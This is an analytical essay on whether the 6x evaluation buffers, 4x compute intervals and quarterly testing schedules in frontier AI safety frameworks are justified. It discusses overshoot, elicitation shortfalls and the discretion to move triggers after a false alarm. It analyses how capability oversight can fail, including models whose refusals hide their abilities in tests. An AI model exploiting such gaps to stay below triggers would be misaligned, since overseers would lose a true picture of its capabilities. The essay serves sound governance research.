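# Are the evaluation buffers in frontier AI safety frameworks arbitrary?

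## What evaluation buffers are and which frameworks state their size

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve frameworks were public by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

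Most of these frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone without training build a known biological weapon. The company then tests how close its models are to the threshold. If a model reaches it before the safeguards are ready, the company promises to halt deployment, development or both. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in seven.

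Companies test their models from time to time, and models improve between tests. A model can therefore pass the capability threshold before the company has noticed and acted, which is called overshoot. To prevent it, a company can pick an easier test result, the evaluation trigger, and commit to act when a model reaches it. The buffer is the distance between the evaluation trigger and the capability threshold. The evaluation interval is how much a model may grow, or how much time may pass, between two rounds of testing. Critics of the frameworks object that companies picked the sizes of the buffer and the interval without giving numerical reasons.

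Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a narrow task). A test measures only the ability that testers manage to draw out, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse the test questions too. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model without retraining it from scratch. These post-training enhancements can make a test result out of date even though the model itself has not changed. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

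The other is effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and effective compute adjusts it for better methods: it is the compute the old methods would have needed for the same performance. If a new technique halves the compute needed to reach some level, a run that uses the technique counts double. A fourfold rise in effective compute can thus come from four times the hardware time, or from twice the hardware time and methods that are twice as efficient. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a rough conversion: a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. (That fits the usual practice of enlarging the training data along with the model, under which compute grows with the square of model size. The square root of six is about 2.4.)

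Effective compute measures what goes into a model or how well it performs in general, while a capability threshold concerns one dangerous ability. With a "6x" buffer, the evaluation is set to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability would appear. To set that trigger, a company has to estimate how the ability will grow with scale in models that nobody has trained yet.

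### Anthropic's protocol of September 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to show early signs of autonomous self-replication. A model also counted as ASL-3 if it met either condition only after post-training enhancements that cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The capability threshold therefore already made some allowance for what a thief could do with a stolen model.

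In its evaluation protocol, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to stop short of a capability threshold. Companies train models in discrete sizes, so the next model may be much bigger than the last. Testing a model in the middle of training takes effort, and serious tests take a long time because they will probably require fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore decided to set its tests to trigger at "slightly lower capability levels" than the ones it worried about, and to run them at fixed intervals.

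Before each training run, Anthropic staff forecast what the model will be able to do, including how likely it is to reach the next ASL. The forecast informs executives and the board but is not binding. During training and fine-tuning, Anthropic tests for next-level abilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even if this happens mid-run. It also tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools, which a company can make without starting a new run. The tests may come in stages, with a simple multiple-choice test first and more demanding tests only for models that do well on it.

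If a model reaches the evaluation trigger and the security measures for the next level already exist, Anthropic activates them and training goes on. If they do not exist, Anthropic pauses training and studies how dangerous the model is. What happens next depends on the finding:

- If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
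- If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down access to the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model). Senior staff, including the chief executive, then consider whether to delete them.
- If the alarm went off too early and the model is not near the next level, Anthropic builds new tests and updates the policy before it resumes training.

A separate rule covers a model that is already on sale and turns out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw such a model altogether.

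Anthropic wrote that it had "aimed to set" the size of the buffer at 6x, a figure it later withdrew. Its only explanation was that the buffer is larger than the 4x interval between tests "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". This explains why the buffer should exceed the interval, but a buffer of 4.5x or 40x would also exceed it. Deriving 6x would require knowing how long the tests take and how much a model grows in the meantime, and the policy contains neither figure. Anthropic gave no derivation at all for the 4x interval. It did say that higher safety levels might call for tests every 2x, or for a more conservative buffer to allow for progress in post-training and elicitation, but it published no rule for how far these considerations should change the numbers.

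In the protocol, Anthropic defined an overly conservative test as one that creates a buffer greater than 6x, and planned to replace such a test if the model proved not to be near the next level. So 6x was close to a maximum as well as a minimum. This makes the missing explanation matter more, because a cautious evaluator could use a larger buffer without consequence if 6x were only a minimum.

### One model, two rounds of tests

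If a model would gain a dangerous ability at 600 units of effective compute, a 6x buffer sets the evaluation trigger at 100 units. Anthropic's rule allows the model's effective compute to grow 4x between tests.

In the worst case, the first test happens when the model is at 99, just short of the trigger of 100, so training continues. The next test comes at four times that, 396, and sets off the alarm. By then the interval between tests has used up 4x of the 6x buffer, and the model can grow by only about another 1.5x before it reaches 600.

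The remaining slack is the buffer divided by the interval, here 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If Anthropic stopped training at the second test, the model would stay at 396 and the slack wouldn't be needed. But Anthropic wanted training to continue during testing, so the tests have to finish before the model's compute has grown by half. If a single run on a fixed set of chips accumulates compute at a steady pace and reaches 594 after 90 days, the model passes 396 on day 60. The testers then have 30 days to do the fine-tuning, run the tests, interpret the results and, if the run is due to go past 594, persuade someone to stop it.

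Most cases leave more room than this. If a test falls at 101, nearly the whole 6x is left. If it falls at 200, halfway between 100 and 400 in multiplicative terms, 3x is left. The three-month rule can also bring the second test forward when a model is growing slowly, though whether it usually would depends on growth rates, which the policy does not discuss. Still, a company that promises never to overshoot has to plan for the worst case, where the slack matters.

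The example also assumes that the trigger is actually at 100. Suppose the testers elicit poorly, so that the alarm goes off only for models at 150 or more. A model tested at 149 raises no alarm, and by the next test it is at 596. The 1.5x error in placing the trigger has used up all the slack, even if the tests take no time. A new post-training enhancement worth 1.5x in effective compute, found after the last test, would do the same. Anthropic was counting on the buffer to absorb such problems. It wrote that models in mid-training may look weaker than they are because they have not finished fine-tuning, and it named the buffer as part of the remedy. In the worst case, the same 1.5x has to cover the time for testing, the weakness of mid-training tests and any shortfall in elicitation.

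### Numbers in other frameworks

Frameworks have mostly given numbers for the interval, which limits how far a model can drift between two tests, rather than for the buffer, which determines how early the alarm goes off. The interval alone does not prevent overshoot. If the trigger and the threshold were both 600, a model could be at 599 without raising an alarm and reach 2,396 by the next test, 4x later. The table lists the figures in four frameworks.

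| Framework | Date | Interval | Buffer | What became of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | 4x effective compute, and every 3 months | 6x effective compute (an aim) | Anthropic later withdrew the 6x |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) | December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure | The 2025 version ties tests to deployments |
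| Google, version 1.0 | May 2024 | 6x effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning | Gone from version 2.0, February 2025 |
| NAVER (2024) | 2024 | 3 months, or sooner if performance rises 6x | No figure | Gone from version 2.0, July 2026 |

Google is the only other company in the table to have sized a buffer, and it did so in a footnote. The main text of its 2024 framework gives the interval between evaluations, with Google "aiming to evaluate" its models every 6x in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The footnote describes "early warning evaluations", which Google would design so that it was confident a model would pass them before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of the capability threshold. A model that passes these evaluations triggers the warning. A critical post on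 the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, also takes this to mean a buffer of at least 6x.

Google's reason for the buffer was the gap between rounds of testing, and it made the two equal. This has some logic, but it leaves a slack of 1, which means no spare margin. In the example above, a model that just misses the trigger at 99 is next tested at 594, about 1% short of the threshold. Google would have had to stop training at once, or else rely on the alarm going off earlier than the minimum. The words "at least" allowed Google to design alarms that went off earlier, even 10x early, but it is impossible to tell how much extra margin Google intended, because it attached no probability to "confident". Neither Google nor Anthropic stated an error tolerance, the probability of overshoot that a company is willing to accept.

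Google published these two figures on 17 May 2024 and aimed to have the framework in force by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it replaced the document with version 2.0, which omits both figures. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company tests its strongest models "regularly" and uses an "alert threshold" to flag when a model may reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress suggests that the buffer "is no longer adequate".

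Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, keeps that sentence nearly unchanged and is more specific about timing. Under the framework, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It fully assesses later versions of the model only if they show a material rise in capability that could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. The glossary puts alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than capability thresholds. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still Google's newest edition in late September 2026.

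Google's later wording has some merit because it defines the buffer by its purpose, which is to last until the next assessment. A buffer defined that way can grow when progress speeds up, while a fixed 6x cannot. But outsiders could check at least some things about 6x, such as whether it exceeded the interval or how it compared with the growth from one model to the next, and "marginally earlier" gives them nothing to check.

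OpenAI set the shortest compute interval of the four and relied on forecasts where Anthropic and Google relied on distance. Its 2023 framework applied the stricter rules both to models that had reached a given risk level and to models "forecasted to reach" it. In one made-up scenario, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still to be trained will reach the highest level of cyber risk within six months. OpenAI then stops work on that model until safeguards are in place. A good forecast of this kind can serve the same purpose as a buffer, and perhaps serve it better. OpenAI did not say how far ahead it had to forecast, and the six months in the scenario are not a rule.

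By April 2025, OpenAI had dropped the 2x interval from its description of what it tests. It now tested every frontier model it planned to release, agents that substantially extended the frontier of capability, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. It wrote in the same document that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing models more often as a result. It did not give this as its reason for dropping the interval, but a compute interval is less useful when capability rises without much new compute.

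NAVER, a South Korean internet company, tested quarterly, with an extra round if performance rose sixfold. This sixfold figure is vaguer than Google's similar one because NAVER wrote of "performance" and added only that the amount of computing can serve as an indicator of it. The schedule applied to the risk of losing control of AI systems, while NAVER handled misuse through a separate procedure with no interval. METR does not list NAVER among the companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds, so there was also no threshold for a buffer to precede. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) dropped the quarterly interval and the sixfold figure, and moved the focus from individual models to the services built on them.

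Beyond these four, few frameworks seem to give a number for the buffer. METR counted nine out of twelve frameworks that specify when or how often the company will test, including those of Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The nine common elements by which METR compares the frameworks include the timing of tests but not the size of the buffer.

The number six appears in three of the four frameworks in the table. Anthropic used it as the buffer, Google as both the buffer and the interval, and NAVER as the rise in performance that called for an extra test. Google may have borrowed the figure from Anthropic, whose policy it cited in its first footnote. Neither Google nor NAVER explained why it chose six.

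## Five things the charge of arbitrariness can mean

Someone who calls the 6x buffer arbitrary may have any of five complaints in mind:

- It is unexplained: the company published no reason for the number.
- It is underdetermined: whatever reasons exist would support many other numbers just as well.
- It is uncalibrated: no data connect the number to a rate of failure.
- It is in the wrong unit: a multiple of effective compute does not measure how far a model is from a dangerous ability.
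- It is adjustable: the company can move the number when it gets in the way.

It is easy to slide from one of these to another, and they are not equally serious. Three familiar conventions help to separate them: a speed limit, the age of majority and the 5% significance level. (Under that last rule, which many sciences use, a result counts as a finding only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.)

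### Speed limits, birthdays and significance tests

All three conventions are underdetermined. Nobody could show that adulthood should begin at 18 rather than at 18 and four months, or that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is better than one of 29. This does no harm, because the line has to go somewhere, a round number is easy to remember, and people benefit from all using the same one. If the only problem with 6x were that 5.5x or 7x would have worked as well, the buffer would not need to change.

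A missing explanation is worse, but it can be fixed. Drivers accept road signs that don't give reasons because a highway authority can usually provide them when asked. A company that has good reasons for its number can publish them without changing the number. If it has none, one of the other complaints probably applies too.

The 5% significance level is underdetermined but calibrated. The number five is a convention, but where there is no real effect and the test's assumptions hold, about one test in twenty will raise a false alarm. A reader who finds this too lax can ask for 1% and know that the rate will fall to about one in a hundred. Speed limits are more loosely calibrated, since researchers can count the deaths at 30 and at 40. The age of majority is the least calibrated of the three, because no legislature derives it from a measured rate of bad decisions by 18-year-olds. But a mistake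 about one 18-year-old usually does little harm, and lawmakers have millions of cases to learn from. An AI company will see a model cross a given capability threshold only once or a few times, and a single mistake could do a great deal of harm.

The unit complaint is like an objection to a speed limit posted in engine revolutions per minute. In any one gear, revolutions track speed perfectly, but a driver who shifts up can go much faster and stay within the limit. Effective compute tracks general performance in a similar way, but a change in training data or methods could bring a model closer to a particular dangerous ability than its effective compute suggests. How often this happens is an empirical question.

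A threshold loses any calibration it had if the people it binds can change it after seeing the result. Changing it in advance does no harm, as when a legislature changes the speed limit for everyone. But suppose a researcher gets a result that is significant at the 7% level and then announces that the standard was 10% all along. The new rule doesn't have a false-alarm rate of 10%, because nobody knows what standard the researcher would have announced if the result had come in at 12%.

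### Which critics make which complaint

The industry's guidance treats an explanation of the interval as optional. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out a preliminary consensus among the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. According to the brief, a framework "should" give a rationale for its capability thresholds. It should also state how often the company will assess risks, for example at "every 2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions". But companies "may" include a rationale for their approach to assessment. The brief gives no figure for the buffer.

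The three multiples match the compute intervals in the early frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the Forum seems to have collected its members' numbers rather than chosen among them. It gives no reason to prefer 2x to 6x, which makes the interval underdetermined as well as unexplained. The Forum also changed the unit from effective compute, which the companies mostly used, to "capabilities". It is unclear what a fourfold increase in capabilities would be, since a model that scores 40% on a test can't score 160% on it.

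The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which came out a month after Anthropic's first policy, recommends "intentionally lower buffer thresholds" to avoid overshoot, but gives neither a size for them nor a method for choosing one. The gap is understandable because the government offered the document as a menu of emerging practices rather than requirements, but it left companies with no outside standard to meet.

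Outside critics have mostly asked companies to justify numbers other than the buffer. Kasirzadeh (2024) comes closest to the charge of arbitrariness in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objecting to a "lack of clear and rigorous justification" for quantitative thresholds. These thresholds define a catastrophe in Anthropic's policy as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh worries that companies could manipulate such unjustified thresholds to put their systems in a lower risk class. On the buffer, Kasirzadeh asks only that it be larger for the higher safety levels, as a precaution. This objection is about size, so a company could satisfy it by going from 6x to 10x without explaining or calibrating the new number.

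The demand for calibration is more common, but it too is usually aimed at the capability threshold. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and finds that the frameworks often don't state explicitly why the company chose its thresholds or how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) calls for Anthropic to define its safety levels by absolute risk, as regulators of other hazardous industries do. It reports the 4x and three-month intervals without objecting to them, and describes Anthropic's monitoring during training as fairly strong.

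Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) address the buffer more directly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They hold that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, but they don't say how large a margin should be. They also warn that companies without a defined risk tolerance may be unable to show that they have calibrated their thresholds properly. Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors, had earlier made a much broader criticism than any complaint about a multiple of compute. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he rejected the whole approach and argued that companies would do better to start from existing risk management practice.

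The unit complaint has fewer advocates. The OECD's summary in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that several participants at the AI Action Summit in Paris raised the difficulty of translating between thresholds for risk and thresholds for capability. A buffer in effective compute adds another translation, from compute to capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, noted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that companies can't observe effective compute directly and must infer it from benchmarks, which gives noisy estimates. He was discussing a different rule, one triggered by a thousandfold rise in effective compute within a year. Noise is also a milder problem than a wrong unit, because a noisy measurement can still track the right quantity.

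So the full charge against 6x has to be put together from criticisms that people mostly aimed at something else.

### The objection, premise by premise

The strongest version of the charge concerns calibration, and it runs as follows:

1. A margin gives assurance only if someone has tied it to a tolerated chance of overshoot.
2. No framework states such a tie.
3. Therefore the margins in the frameworks give no known assurance.

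Premise 1 is too strong if "assurance" covers any gain in safety. A company that tests at every 4x increase and has no buffer can overshoot almost fourfold, and we can tell that a 6x buffer improves on that without knowing any probabilities. Other things being equal, a rough margin is safer than none, so companies would make matters worse if they dropped their buffers until they had calibrated them.

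Other things aren't always equal, though. Anthropic set the buffer above the interval so that it could keep training while the tests ran. A company with a buffer of only 4x that stopped training for its tests would get about the same worst-case protection. If the dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute, as in the earlier example, this company's trigger would be 150. A model that just missed the trigger at 149 would reach 596 by the next test, and training would stop there. Under Anthropic's rule, a model tested at 396 could also come close to 600 by the time the results were in. In the worst case, then, training during the tests uses up the extra 1.5x.

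The companies also wanted the buffer to show more than an improvement over having no buffer. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that by following its scheme it intended to "avoid ever training a model that presents risks we aren't prepared to handle". Whether 6x is enough for that depends on how often it would fail and how much failure is acceptable. Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form, that a margin shows the risk of overshoot is acceptably low only if someone has tied it to a chance of overshoot they would tolerate. A company could do this roughly, for example by writing "less than one in ten, judging by our last six models".

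Choosing the tolerance would still involve convention. For accidents that kill a thousand people or more, the maximum tolerances that Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite vary by a factor of a million, from 1 in 10,000 a year, which the British safety regulator set in 1991 and later tightened, to 1 in 10 billion a year for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. An overshoot is only a step towards such a disaster, so regulators could tolerate a higher chance of it. If, for illustration, one overshoot in a thousand led to a disaster, the looser standard would permit a 1 in 10 chance of overshoot each year and the stricter one a 1 in 10 million chance. Two regulators could therefore want very different buffers, but each could say what its buffer was for, and people could argue about the difference.

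Premise 2 holds for what companies have published. Anthropic put a number on its buffer, but neither it nor Google stated an error tolerance. Stelling and colleagues' assessment of twelve companies also supports the premise, since none earned even 25% of the marks for defining a risk tolerance of any kind. A defender could reply that company staff know more than they publish. Anthropic's staff made forecasts before each training run, and a few years of these, compared with the results, would begin to form a calibration record. But the forecasts were internal, so any assurance they gave was available only inside the company.

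The argument shows that the margins give no *known* assurance, which is weaker than showing that they give none. It leaves open that 6x was generous, so a critic can't use it to conclude that 6x was too small.

### Whether a fixed number makes breaches visible

Uncalibrated numbers can also be defended on the grounds that they let outsiders see when a company breaks a commitment. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. A fixed interval meets this standard fairly well. Anyone who has two dates can tell whether a company has kept to a three-month schedule, and when commenters on Stein-Perlman's post mentioned a three-day violation by Anthropic, nobody disputed that it had happened. The 4x interval is harder to check because outsiders rarely know a model's effective compute, but the company's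 staff can check it.

The defence is much weaker for the buffer, because nobody can look up the distance between an evaluation trigger and an ability that no model yet has. Anthropic's tests for autonomous abilities show the difficulty. Its 2023 policy set the capability threshold at 50% success on a class of tasks. In its evaluation of Claude 3, Anthropic set the trigger at passing half of just five tasks, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one attempt in ten.

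A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that if the five tasks were typical of the class, this trigger was not clearly below the threshold. A model that had already passed the threshold could easily manage only two of the five. (If a model passes half of all such tasks, and the five are independent draws, it will pass two or fewer half the time.) The commenter guessed that the lenient pass rule was meant to supply the margin. Perhaps it did, but converting that leniency into a multiple of effective compute would require an estimate of how task success grows with scale. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether the company kept a 6x buffer, a 2x buffer or none.

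### Clause 2a and the power to move the trigger

The adjustability complaint is based on clause 2a of the 2023 policy, which let Anthropic replace a test and resume training after a false alarm. The clause applied if the evaluation "is determined to be overly conservative", with a buffer of more than 6x, and if Anthropic also confirmed that the model was not close to next-level risks.

The clause kept the 6x buffer but changed the point it was measured from. If the dangerous ability would appear at 600 units and a test went off at 50, the buffer was 12x. A replacement test that went off at 100 would bring it back to 6x. There is a good case for such a rule, because early tests are crude and some will go off for harmless models. A company that had to stay paused after every false alarm would also have a strong reason to write insensitive tests.

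Applying the clause requires knowing whether the threshold is at 600 or at, say, 200, because a test that went off at 50 left a buffer of 12x in the first case and 4x in the second. No model has reached the threshold, so the company has to estimate it, and makes that estimate after the test has gone off, when training has stopped and the company is losing money. Clause 2a also doesn't say who decides whether a test was too conservative. Evidence that a buffer is too small, on the other hand, may arrive only after a model has passed the threshold.

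The commenter aysja made the commercial side of this argument on LessWrong, in reply to an essay on Anthropic's safety strategy. The comment says that one of the first things Anthropic planned to do after an alarm was to question whether the alarm meant anything. It argues that the evidence would nearly always be ambiguous and that a long enough pause could put the company out of business, so aysja doubted that Anthropic would stop for anything short of unequivocal evidence. The comment is about Anthropic's discretion to interpret test results. It does not mention the 6x figure or claim that Anthropic had ever used the clause in bad faith.

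aysja also called the policy a formal-sounding description of companies eyeballing the risk, and that goes a little too far. Before training could resume under clause 2a, the board had to approve the updated policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors, and Anthropic had to publish the change. A driver who must get the new speed limit approved and posted by the roadside is more constrained than one who can simply ignore the sign. Still, no one outside Anthropic's own governance had a veto, and the policy did not require anyone to show that the new trigger was still far enough from the threshold.

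Anthropic could also rewrite the rules as a whole. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee on the day version 3.0 came out in February 2026, points out that the company always had this power, though readers could easily think it had bound itself permanently. Revision is reasonable in a young field, but, as Stelling and colleagues note, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening without change logs that give reasons. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, includes a case about the interval. When Anthropic moved to publishing risk reports every three to six months, it announced the new schedule in a post but didn't say there that it had removed the 4x trigger for a full assessment.

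The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to a change log that records every difference from the previous version. It also candidly states that Anthropic cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so more of the decision is now made after the results are known.

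## Whether 4x, 6x and three months follow from measured rates of progress

How long a 4x interval or a 6x buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's first policy included no growth rate, but Anthropic added one thirteen months later, in a footnote to the October 2024 edition. It had introduced a capability threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it had to estimate the normal speed to define "dramatically".

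### Turning multiples into days

Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35x a year between early 2018 and early 2024. This is the product of three annual factors: 4.2x from growth in the compute used to train frontier models, 2.8x from better algorithms, and 3x from post-training enhancements. Anthropic took the first two figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and called the third an "informal estimate".

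If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it takes log *m* ÷ log *g* years to grow *m*-fold. The table applies this formula to three rates. The last row assumes two years' worth of growth in one year, which is 35 × 35, or about 1,200x. Anthropic did not publish these conversions. They are illustrations that assume steady growth.

| Growth in effective compute | 4x takes | 6x takes | 1.5x slack lasts | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
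|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8x a year (no post-training) | 6.7 months | 8.7 months | 60 days | 1.9x | 3.4x |
| 35x a year | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 42 days | 2.4x | 5.9x |
| 35x a year, at double the pace | 2.3 months | 3.0 months | 21 days | 5.9x | 35x |

The informal estimate that post-training is worth 3x a year doesn't matter very much here. The slack would last 47 days if the figure were 2x and 35 days if it were 6x.

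At the trend rate, a model would take about six weeks to grow from 4x to 6x. That looks like enough time, since Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it would ideally finish its tests and decide what to do within about a month. But under the 2023 rules, a model growing at that rate would be tested at three months, before it reached 4x. It would have grown 2.4x by then, leaving 2.5x of the buffer, or another three months. The 4x rule triggers a test first only if a model grows 4x in less than three months, and at that speed it would go from 4x to 6x in 27 days at most.

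(Within a single run on a fixed set of chips, as in the earlier example, proportional growth slows down as the run goes on, so the testers get longer than this.)

The most charitable derivation of 6x assumes that a model grows as quickly as the two rules allow, 4x in three months, and that the tests take one more month. The model grows another 1.6x during that month, so the buffer has to be about 6.3x. Growth of 4x a quarter is roughly one and a half times the trend pace, which seems a sensible allowance for a busy period. So 6x is a reasonable buffer for a company that tests quarterly and needs a month to run the tests.

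Anthropic published no such reasoning, though, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. The same derivation gives 5x with two weeks of testing and 10x with two months. If the model grows at the trend rate instead, quarterly tests plus a month of testing require only 3.3x. At twice that rate, they require about 11x. The derivation also assumes the 4x interval, which the growth rates don't determine, and makes no allowance for weak elicitation. Measured growth is therefore compatible with 6x, but also with buffers half or nearly twice that size.

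### Three months or six months of better techniques

The 4x rule can catch only gains that its measure, effective compute, reflects. Anthropic defined effective compute in 2023 to include better fine-tuning, but its example of how to track it was cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Giving a model a web browser or a better prompt does not change that loss. In 2024 Anthropic explicitly tied effective compute to the pretrained model and left the other gains to the calendar rule, explaining that it did not yet have a metric for them.

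Yet the same document contains a rough rate for these gains, the informal 3x a year, which can be used to check the calendar rule. At that rate, post-training enhancements add about 1.3x in three months, which fits within the 1.5x slack, and about 1.7x in six months, which exceeds it.

In the running example, the threshold is 600 units. More pretraining brings a model that just misses the trigger to 396 units by the next test. Adding three months of better techniques makes it perform like a model at about 520 units. Adding six months of them instead makes it perform like a model at about 690, which is above the threshold.

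This too is an illustration, not a calculation Anthropic published. It assumes that the informal estimate is right, that the gains arrive evenly and multiply with the gains from compute, and that they raise the dangerous ability as much as general performance. It also assumes that the tests take no time. Even the three-month case leaves only 1.15x for everything else that could go wrong.

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. It dropped the 6x buffer in the same edition, so the six-month interval never officially had to fit within the 1.5x slack. But if it had kept the buffer, six months of growth at the trend rate would have reached 5.9x, nearly the full 6x, even without a model that grew unusually fast.

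### How much a single technique can add

An average of 3x a year could hide large gains from individual techniques. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. Anthropic's 2024 policy links to their survey. They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain, and they define it in four steps:

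1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model would need to match the second result without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

They mostly looked for published cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. Such cases give a lower bound on the technique's gain. One is Toolformer, a fairly small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests is more than 20x. The gain was more than 7x on another set of questions, and there was no significant gain on translation, even though the model had a translation tool.

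Results in the survey vary just as widely. Showing a model a few solved examples produced a gain of about 2x on some tests and more than 26x on another. Training a model on human feedback produced a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions but none on many other language tasks. Most of the techniques gained more than 5x on at least one benchmark, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

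Twelve of the thirteen techniques with a clear figure in the survey's summary table exceed 6x on at least one benchmark. The thirteenth, a set of methods for choosing among a model's candidate programs, reaches about 6x. So nearly any of them could use up Anthropic's whole buffer if it appeared just after a test and helped as much with the dangerous ability as with the benchmark where it helped most.

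That condition is doubtful, and the count overstates the danger in some ways. It uses each technique's best result, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a 5x gain on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute. They also have little confidence in any individual estimate. Most importantly, a buffer only has to cover techniques the testers don't yet have. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold already allowed for cheap enhancements, so good testers would have used most known techniques before comparing a model with the trigger.

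However, the survey found that new techniques worth more than 6x on at least one benchmark appeared nearly once a quarter from 2020 to 2023, and it was not exhaustive. Gains also sometimes combine. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth more than 67x on mathematics benchmarks, and more than 2,000x when researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer.

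Whether 3x or 20x is the relevant number depends on how narrow the dangerous ability is. A broad ability, such as running a business without help, probably improves at something like the average rate, because any one technique helps with only part of it. A narrow ability may depend on a single missing piece. Davidson and colleagues mention chemists who connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware, which let it plan and carry out the synthesis of several substances. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer" for this kind of reason, and the techniques they survey suggest that 6x gives little protection for narrow abilities.

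The survey predates reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This training comes after pretraining and seems to have affected the overall trend in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of capability and reports a clear acceleration in several of them around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. An informal estimate of 3x a year based on the period before May 2024 would miss most of this acceleration.

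### What a multiple of compute buys

All of these calculations assume that a given multiple of effective compute always adds the same amount of ability. Prediction loss gives reason to doubt this. Suppose a model's loss falls by 5% each time its compute triples. A 6x increase in compute then lowers the loss by about 8%, whatever the starting point. But nobody can tell from an 8% drop whether the model has learned to plan a cyberattack, because the drop could come from a slightly better grasp of everything or from a large gain in a few subjects.

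Anthropic's 2024 measure improved on this. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted set of tasks relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question. This ties the measure more closely to dangerous capabilities, but a weighted average can still change very little when performance on one task rises sharply.

Another measure of progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR records how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, tests a model on them, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR first estimated that the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary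 on the trend, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

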